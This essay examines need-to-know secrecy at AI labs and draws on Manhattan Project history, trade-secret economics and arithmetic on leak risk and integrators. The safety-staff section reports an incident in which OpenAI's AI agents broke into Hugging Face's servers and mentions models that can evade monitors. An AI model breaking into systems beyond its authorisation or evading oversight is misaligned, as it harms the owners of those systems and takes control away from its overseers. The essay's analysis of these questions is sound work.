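The tents covered conversation as well as code and data, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), a summary of the story. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that colleagues could discuss o1 in shared office space only if OpenAI had cleared them for the project. Working across teams became harder, and development slowed. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. The same person said that OpenAI later began to tell more people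 about the particular things they needed to know, but not about other things.

An all-or-nothing tent is a crude form of need-to-know. A researcher who needs one result from a project either learns nothing, which is bad for research, or learns the whole project, which is bad for security. The complaint may therefore apply more to the early version of OpenAI's system than to compartments in general.

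The tent did not stop o1 from being a major advance. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei, who runs a competitor, credited OpenAI with the first reasoning models, which he said had reduced the need for more training data. But o1's success doesn't show that the tent was harmless, because OpenAI did not run a second, open project for comparison, and nobody has published a comparison between tented and open projects at any lab. Companies also tend to hide the work they consider most promising, so secret projects will look successful on average even if secrecy slows every one of them.

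It is also unclear how much time the secrecy gained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a competing reasoning model in January 2025. OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but keeping secrets from colleagues could not have prevented such training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as their example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer once a product is out. Internal secrecy therefore protects such an idea mainly until release.

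### The Manhattan Project

Need-to-know is much better documented in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran it from September 1942, wrote in his memoir that each member had to understand his own part in the effort thoroughly, "that, and nothing more" (quoted in Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his*, 2025).

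Manhattan Project workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without General Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Only Groves knew about the entire project. Thousands of workers did not know what they were helping to make, but the historian Steven Shapin considers the limits on elite scientists more important, because those scientists could have understood the rest of the work.

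One of those scientists, the physicist Leo Szilard, complained that Groves's rule delayed the work. Szilard was well informed, because he had worked on the bomb from the beginning and knew what his colleagues could not tell each other. But he was not a neutral witness, because he was also in a dispute with the project's leaders over who should control it. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves recalled that James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had warned him to expect trouble. Conant told him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project and resented Conant and Vannevar Bush because they were not nuclear physicists.

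Szilard sometimes favored secrecy. Amodei told Patel he admired Szilard for keeping his early discoveries secret and giving a patent to the British Admiralty. Reading about this was part of why Amodei showed his own early document about scaling AI to only a few people. Szilard wanted to keep the discovery from Nazi Germany but objected to Groves keeping it from Szilard's own colleagues, and one can agree with him on both points.

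Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the atomic bomb, insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists could discuss one another's work. He thought these exchanges were essential for solving difficult problems. As a result, Los Alamos, which had to fit all the pieces together, was the most open part of a very secretive project.

The bomb's success doesn't settle who was right. Groves could say that the project succeeded under his rule, and Oppenheimer's supporters could reply that it succeeded where Oppenheimer had relaxed it. The rule had other exceptions. In a talk transcribed by the Nuclear Museum, Richard Feynman recalls that before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Robert Wilson sent him, then a young colleague, to Chicago to visit every group and learn its problems in detail.

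### Nine problems in three months

Feynman later recalled that the army had recruited clever young men with engineering ability to calculate how the bomb would behave, using IBM punched-card machines. Under need-to-know, nobody told them what the numbers meant, and they solved three problems in their first nine months.

Feynman then took over the group. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to tell the men what the calculations were for. The men became excited, improved the methods and worked at night without supervision. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that they solved nine problems in the next three months, up from one every three months before.

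The explanation may not account for the whole increase, though Feynman more or less says it does. The group had also changed managers. By Feynman's account, his predecessor had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, thought Feynman was far more able than anyone else in it, and told Web of Stories that he was a wizard with the IBM machines as well as in physics. The men had also had nine months of practice, and much of the setup work must have been done during the first problems.

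Each problem was a set of cards that went round the machines in a cycle. The group also found that, by using cards of different colours, they could run two or three problems at once, each at a different stage. LANL's own history allows a partial check on how much this mattered. It also gives three months for a calculation before the changes, but just under three weeks afterwards. At about three weeks each, nine problems would take 27 weeks one after another, so finishing them in 13 weeks means running about two at a time. Overlapping the problems would then account for about a factor of two in the speed-up, and faster work on each problem for a little over four.

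Telling the men what they were doing may still have had a large effect. Feynman says they invented several of the improvements themselves, and people who see only meaningless numbers are unlikely to invent much. Some of the better methods may therefore have come from the explanation, rather than being a separate cause of the gain. But the men also had a new manager, more experience and a new procedure, so the ninefold gain is poor evidence of how much the explanation helped. Feynman's account may also be inexact, because he gave it some thirty years later to an audience that expected to be entertained.

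His men had not been told what their own task was for, which is a milder restriction than being kept from other groups' results. Researchers at an AI lab know that they are training a language model and roughly why, so they would gain less than these men did from being told the purpose of their work. They might gain as much, though, from seeing what another team has found.

### The spies

Several Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, and its openness did not keep them out or expose them in time. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Bethe's division, and Theodore Hall, another physicist, passed on details of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on sketches of parts from his workshop. The project had investigated its staff, censored their letters and fenced in the laboratory, and it still had more than one spy, which is good support for Amodei's second premise.

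Stricter compartments might not have stopped them. Fuchs worked on the implosion calculations himself, so any sensible list of people cleared to see them would have included him. Greenglass could see the parts he was helping to make without attending a colloquium. Compartments would probably have reduced what Fuchs and Hall learned outside their own work, which is all that Amodei's scheme is meant to do, but the Soviet Union would still have received some of the most valuable information.

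Rules that get in the way of people's work can also create new weaknesses. After the war, the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann had to decide which Los Alamos documents the government could release. He grew tired of running to the guarded vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. Feynman needed a paper one Saturday and guessed the combination, 27-18-28, from the first digits of the mathematical constant e, and it opened all nine cabinets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the main ways that AI secrets could leak.

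### Oak Ridge

The clearest harm from need-to-know in Feynman's memoir was a safety risk rather than a delay. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was learning to separate the explosive form of uranium. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the product, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting, though the army objected that information from Los Alamos should stay in one place. At the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

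The army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and had reasoned that the plant would never hold that much at once. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them much more effective. Feynman estimated that in water, about a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that would kill people nearby.

Two groups at Los Alamos calculated the safe amounts, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain them. Feynman found dangers that Segrè had missed, such as large lots of boxes on either side of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The plant then set up groups to make their own calculations, and its engineers began to redesign the equipment.

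The officers who decided what people at the plant needed to know did not understand the physics well enough to judge, and the physicists at Los Alamos who understood the danger hadn't seen the plant. It took a visitor with both kinds of knowledge to notice the problem, and he was there because of some faulty measurements. Before his visit, the plant could have met every production target while becoming more dangerous.

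### What safety staff can see

AI labs could have a similar problem with their safety work. People who judge whether a model is dangerous may need to know how one team trained it, what it did in another team's tests and which safeguards failed. A model's skill at hacking and its skill at evading monitors might each seem manageable in separate reports but alarming together. A lab could release excellent models on schedule even though nobody responsible for safety has seen all the evidence.

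Some observers worried about this with OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and assigned areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior people in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) concluded that no single team now had the complete view.

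TNW later added a correction. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. TNW admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. Nobody disputes that the work is divided by subject, but at least one person now receives reports on all of it.

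Neither account says that OpenAI stopped these specialists from seeing each other's work, so the evidence points to a division of labour rather than a set of compartments. The change may even help. TNW notes that specialists inside the teams that build the models are closer to the problem, whereas people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that its cybersecurity abilities had reached a critical threshold, so someone in the company could still stop a release. The new arrangement will work badly only if the specialists don't compare what they find.

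Outside evaluators depend even more on what employees are willing and permitted to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the three had done.

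The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

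An outsider can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. METR had published a detailed report on the incident in late August, so it had already learned a lot. But the researchers also feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI applied its rules fairly, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a strong reason to say less.

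## Ways to combine secrecy with exchange

A company has options between telling everyone everything and telling people only what their own task requires. It can put the people who build its main model in one group and let them share freely. It can also split them into separate teams but let a few integrators see everything, let teams use each other's tools without learning how the tools work, or keep results secret for some months before telling the whole lab. How much each option would slow research is still guesswork. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the costs of protecting algorithmic secrets among its open research questions for AI policy.

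### One trusted group

Los Alamos under Oppenheimer was roughly a single trusted group, and so is Meta's TBD Lab. Ideas spread inside such a group about as fast as they would in a fully open lab, and managers don't have to guess which results a colleague will need. But the company loses what people outside the group might have contributed. For example, an engineer in another building may know that a proposed training method will run badly on next year's chips but never hear about the proposal.

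Any member can leak everything, so the company needs the group to be small, loyal or both, and loyalty quickly gets expensive. *Modularity and Intellectual Property Protection* (Baldwin and Henkel, 2015) models how a company might protect a secret that the law doesn't. The secret is worth V while only one company uses it. If an employee takes it and sets up a competitor, the two firms make αV each, less than V in total. One defector is enough to end the monopoly, so the company has to pay every person who knows the secret the full αV to stay.

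Suppose α is 0.1. If the company pays seven people, it keeps 30% of the secret's value. If it pays eight, it keeps 20%, which is no more than it could make by licensing the secret to a competitor at the outset. Buying loyalty therefore makes sense only for fewer than eight people. In the early nineteenth century, when another mill owner tried to lure away some of the gunpowder maker Irénée Du Pont's workers, Du Pont declined to match the offers because more than twenty others knew as much and would expect the same wages.

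AI companies also have contracts and trade-secret law, which make defecting less attractive, so their limit is higher than eight. But a trusted group tends to grow, because frontier training needs people who understand data, chips and evaluation, among other things, and each of them has a good case for joining. A group of several hundred has most of the leak risk of an open company, while everyone outside it still lacks the information.

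### Integrators who see everything

In the 1960s, when Michelin alone knew how to make high-quality steel-belted radial tyres, it separated the making of steel belts from the making of tyres and did not move workers between the two. Only a handful of very senior managers knew the whole process, according to Julia Liebeskind, quoted by Baldwin and Henkel. Anthropic has taken a similar approach by limiting who knows each compute multiplier, as Dario Amodei described on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023.

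Under this arrangement, groups send their results to the integrators and get back a finished recipe, but they don't share results with each other. They can't learn from each other's half-finished work, and the integrators can't ask about a result that nobody has reported. Groups also have reasons to report selectively. Noam Shazeer said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that every researcher wants their own inventions in the final model. If a group's share of chips depends on what the integrators think of it, it will probably report its successes sooner than its failures.

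Internal secrecy may also change how people value what they know. OpenAI's Mark Chen, who worked on Wall Street before AI, told Core Memory that a trader's first instinct after a discovery was to keep it from as many people as possible, because traders were valued for what they knew. He said even colleagues at the same firm didn't trust each other much. Chen was describing one career he was glad to leave, but an AI lab that rewards people for what only they know could develop the same secrecy and distrust.

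The integrators' workload may be manageable, since Chen and a colleague already review about 300 projects at OpenAI. But OpenAI also had a shared code repository, where other people could notice what the two missed. If teams cannot see each other's work, a conflict that the integrators overlook stays in the recipe until somebody works out why the model is worse than expected.

### Sharing a tool but not its workings

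Software engineers routinely use code without knowing how it works inside. The computer scientist David Parnas (1972) explained how to divide a program to make this possible in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. His example is a small program that takes lines of text, makes new versions of each by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. It would make "of silos cost" and "silos cost of" from "cost of silos".

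The obvious plan is to give each team one step: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting or printing. All the steps work on the same stored text, so the teams have to agree on exactly how to store it and rewrite every part if they change that. In Parnas's alternative, one part of the program stores the text and hides how it does so. The other parts request, say, the third character of the second word on line five. Changing how the text is stored then affects only the part that stores it. The teams can also start working separately much sooner, because they need to agree only on the form of the requests.

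Parnas designed his method to make programs easy to change, but it can also protect secrets. A data team could offer the rest of the lab a filter that takes a web page and returns a score for its quality. Everyone would get better training text, but only the data team would know how to build the filter, so other researchers could leak only the scores and the fact that it works. The lab would lose any improvements those researchers might have suggested, and fewer people could spot the filter's faults.

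It matters how a lab divides work between teams. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes defences against hidden tampering with models, suggests separating the teams that handle different stages of data filtering. One might detect spam while another looks for messages hidden in ordinary text, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. This is a sensible defence against sabotage, but it is close to the plan that Parnas rejected. Filters that run one after another on the same pages need compatible formats, and each one changes what the next receives. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that compartments have downsides.

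### Porcelain and compute multipliers

In the eighteenth century, Augustus of Saxony kept a monopoly on European porcelain by imprisoning its inventor in a fortress at Meissen. When the inventor was near death, Augustus ordered him to teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the secrets of the glaze, so neither could set up a competing factory alone. Baldwin and Henkel use the case to show that a company can protect a secret by dividing it.

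Suppose a secret process needs 40 people, and each has a 99% chance of being trustworthy. If they all know the whole process, the chance that at least one will sell it is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. If the company instead divides the process into four parts, with ten people on each, the chance that a given part has at least one untrustworthy person is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A competitor that needs all four parts needs such a person in each, and the chance that all four have one is about one in 12,000.

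The chance that at least one part leaks is still 33%. Dividing the secret helps only if a single part is worth little without the others, but a compute multiplier is often worth a good deal by itself, because a competitor can add it to its own training recipe. IBM had this problem with its System/360 computers. Customers could attach disk drives and printers from other companies, and many IBM engineers left to join or start firms that made such equipment. Frontier labs all train broadly similar models, so many of one lab's improvements should fit another's recipe.

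Some improvements work only with other changes from the same lab. These are less useful to a thief, but groups can't develop them without talking to each other. Porcelain suited Augustus because different people could make the paste and the glaze, and neither was worth much alone. An improvement in AI training is more likely to have only one of these advantages.

Friendships weaken the protection further. Baldwin and Henkel call people who stay or leave together a clan, and they find that a company does best to keep all of a clan's members on the same part. If the members work on several parts, they can pool what they know and rebuild much of the system elsewhere. When a lab moves researchers between teams to spread ideas, it also spreads clans across its compartments.

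### Telling everyone later

A lab can restrict a new result to the people who found it and the integrators, then release it to the whole lab after a fixed time. Unlike the users of a sealed tool, everyone eventually gets the full details, but the wait can slow progress. In the earlier example of four groups, a six-month delay nearly halved the compute multiplier available after a year.

Delaying internal release gives the company a head start only a little longer than the delay. At the earlier leak rate of 0.5% per person per year, 30 people have about a 7% chance of leaking a secret in the first six months. Once the lab tells all 1,000 employees, the first leak comes within two or three months on average. Results also go out of date for colleagues about as quickly as for competitors, so a delay long enough to make a result useless to a competitor makes it nearly useless to the rest of the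 lab.

A company could soften this by tying the release to its training runs instead of the calendar. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, involves only a few big runs a year, and researchers have to fit their improvements into those. If the integrators have already put a result into one run, other groups lose less by not hearing of it until planning for the next run begins. Post-training, which shapes how the model reasons and responds, can absorb improvements almost continuously, so a delay there does more harm.

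Somebody also has to remember to release each result, and the group that holds it may gain nothing by reminding them. Failed experiments never go into a run, so a rule that ties release to runs sets no date for them.

### When training choices interact

All of these arrangements except the single trusted group depend on people being able to improve one part of a model without knowing much about the rest. The main objection is that training choices interact. Some changes produce gains that don't add up when combined, and others work but compete for the same budget. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jeff Dean gave the example of adding text in more languages, which can leave less room for code and make the model worse at programming. Two data teams that can't see each other's plans might each improve their own collection and still leave the model with a poor mixture of data.

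A shared tool can also hide an interaction. The best ratio of text to model size depends on the quality of the text, so someone who used the data team's filter without knowing how much it had improved the text could choose the wrong model size. The mistake would be hard to notice because, as Shazeer said, such faults usually make a model only slightly worse.

Dean would like to build models from modules that teams can train separately. He called the way Google starts pre-training "monolithic" and imagined a few people training a module for Southeast Asian languages, or for the programming language Haskell, and attaching it to a larger model. A hundred teams at Google could then work in parallel. Google could also restrict access to some modules, for example by letting only employees use one trained on internal data.

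Researchers have built models partly along these lines. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), contributors start from the same public model, train separate modules on data they never share, and merge the modules. They can withdraw their data later. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) applies a similar idea to post-training, using expert modules for different subjects and a small router that learns to coordinate them.

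These methods make it easier to keep data and skills apart, but they help less with the secrets that most concern Amodei. A new architecture or training method can affect every module, so everyone who builds a module may need to know about it. Dean acknowledged in early 2025 that Google would need to see evidence before working this way. Shazeer saw an advantage in starting from scratch, because it lets researchers compare complete training runs.

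As long as training remains monolithic, Lambert's 2025 advice in Interconnects is the best practical guide to where information barriers do the least harm. It draws partly on his private conversations with lab leaders. He recommends keeping the core modelling team small as the company grows, and taking advantage of the fact that a small team can fit in one room. He warns against information silos between individuals as well as teams, because people need to build quickly on what their colleagues have just got working.

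Lambert accepts separating groups only if they don't need to design things together. One team can work on post-training methods while others work on the model's character, and large labs often separate their reasoning teams from the rest of post-training. But he warns against separating engineers too much from training, since they can't build tools for the next model without talking to researchers.

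The advice is meant to help labs make good models, not keep secrets, and it comes from people with an interest in making their own labs sound well run. It still offers a useful test: if two groups would need to meet to settle a design, they shouldn't be walled off from each other. Almost any wall inside the core team would fail this test, which is a problem for security because that team probably holds many of the secrets most worth stealing.

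### Twelve improvements in four groups

Suppose a lab has found twelve improvements, three in each of four groups that don't share their findings. Any two improvements might interact, which makes 66 pairs to test. Each group can test the three pairs among its own improvements, for a total of twelve. The other 54 pairs combine improvements from different groups, so no group can test them alone.

| Arrangement | Improvements combined in one model | Pairs someone can test | People able to leak everything |
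|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | 12 | 66 | 1,000 |
| Sealed groups | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Ten integrators | 12 | 66 | 10 |

The integrators look like the best choice because they can combine as much as an open lab, with only 1% as many people able to leak everything. With sealed groups, nobody can leak everything, but the company gets four models with three improvements each.

The integrators protect single secrets much less well. Everyone in a group, about 250 people, still knows each of its improvements, and so do the integrators. At the same leak rate as before, an improvement has about a 73% chance of leaking within a year, compared with 99% in an open lab. Amodei's scheme avoids this by limiting who knows about each improvement, but smaller lists mean more walls. If every improvement had its own list, there would be a wall between the two improvements in each of the 66 pairs.

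The integrators also need enough time to test all 54 pairs before the next large run, which means five or six pairs each. If they have less time, and the lab combines improvements only when someone has tested every pair among them, it will have to leave some improvements out.

| Pairs each integrator has time to test | Improvements combined in one model |
|---|---|
| 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 |
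| 1 | 6 |

With two tests each, the integrators can check 20 pairs. Combining all the improvements from two groups with one from a third takes 15 tests, and adding an eighth improvement would bring the total to 21, one more than they can run. If each improvement has a compute multiplier of 1.15, seven together give 2.66, about half the 5.35 from all twelve. A company that mainly wants the best possible model should now prefer full openness, because anyone in an open lab can run the missing tests, though one that mainly fears losing everything at once may still prefer integrators.

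The problem gets worse as the lab finds more improvements. With 48 instead of 12, 864 pairs would cross a wall, or about 86 for each integrator.

Real labs don't test every pair of changes. By Dean's account, Google tests promising changes together and looks for a cause only if the result is disappointing. This takes far fewer tests, so the second table overstates the integrators' workload. But when a result is disappointing, the lab needs people who understand the changes that were combined, and if groups can't see each other's work, only the integrators understand more than one group's changes.

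### AI agents as integrators and messengers

AI agents now do much of the research at leading labs, and they could take over some of the integrators' work. An agent with access to every group's code could set up all 54 tests in a day and report only which pairs conflict, but it would still need chips to run the tests. Shazeer told the Dwarkesh Podcast that automation would not speed up experiments at the largest scale, so agents would help most with conflicts that show up in small models.

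An agent that reads everything can also carry ideas between groups. Suppose a researcher asks why her new optimizer makes training unstable, and the cause is another group's secret change to the architecture. The agent could explain the conflict, which would solve her problem but reveal the other group's secret. It could instead tell her to lower one setting without giving the reason, much as Parnas's storage module supplies a character without revealing where it is stored. If the agent had no access to the other group's files, it could not help her.

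Labs can enforce limits on access more strictly for agents than for people. Human organisations have to rely on training, monitoring and sanctions to maintain compartments. As *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out, an agent without access to a document can't consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. The drawback is that agents with separate permissions won't let useful information slip, as people in separate compartments sometimes do over lunch.

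An agent with full access creates the opposite problem, because its answers can reveal secrets. The researcher could ask it about twenty variations of her optimizer and work out a good deal about the hidden change. If the company also trains the agent on all its internal code, the model's parameters may retain some of the secrets even after the agent loses access to the files. Whoever controls the agent could also leak anything it can read. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes labs' increasing reliance on their own models for AI research and raises the related concern that insiders could misuse them.

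The most detailed evidence on how agents affect contact between colleagues predates the current models. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). People now asked its model Claude first when they had questions they would once have taken to colleagues. One employee sent it 80–90% of their questions. Another said that because of Claude they relied on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial. About half reported no change in how their team worked together, while others reported less contact with colleagues.

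This could help or hinder the spread of ideas. Anthropic's security team used Claude's coding tool mostly to understand code, including the security implications of different parts of the codebase, which suggests agents help people read work from outside their own team. But someone who asks Claude instead of a colleague misses the chance to hear that another group tried the same thing last month. Agents also lack unwritten knowledge. One engineer found it quicker to do some jobs alone than to explain to Claude the many things they knew about how their team's code worked.

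The survey was not anonymous, covered the staff of a company that sells Claude, and did not track whether ideas moved between groups. Anthropic now says that its employees rely on Claude for most of their daily work, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic's office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company*. But heavy use doesn't show whether ideas are crossing between teams, and no lab appears to have published 2026 figures that measure this.

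In his February 2026 interview with Latent Space, Dean suggested that agents could also improve communication between colleagues. One of the hosts worried that people who each direct 50 agents would become isolated, because too much work would happen in parallel for them to bring a colleague up to date. Dean replied that large human teams don't interact much with each other anyway, and that five people who each manage 50 agents might communicate with "much higher bandwidth" than five people who each have to coordinate a 50-person team.

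Simple arithmetic supports his argument. A group of 250 people contains 31,125 possible pairs, too many for any organisation to keep in touch, while a group of five contains only ten, and all five people can meet every morning. Five people also have far fewer chances to leak a secret than 250 do. If agents can replace most of a large team, a lab could have a trusted group whose members share everything with each other and which is small enough to keep its secrets.

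Dean was speculating, and the host's worry remains, since five people can't discuss work they haven't had time to read. Each of the five would also know much more than a researcher in a large lab does now, so the lab would risk fewer leaks and resignations, but any one of them could do far more harm.
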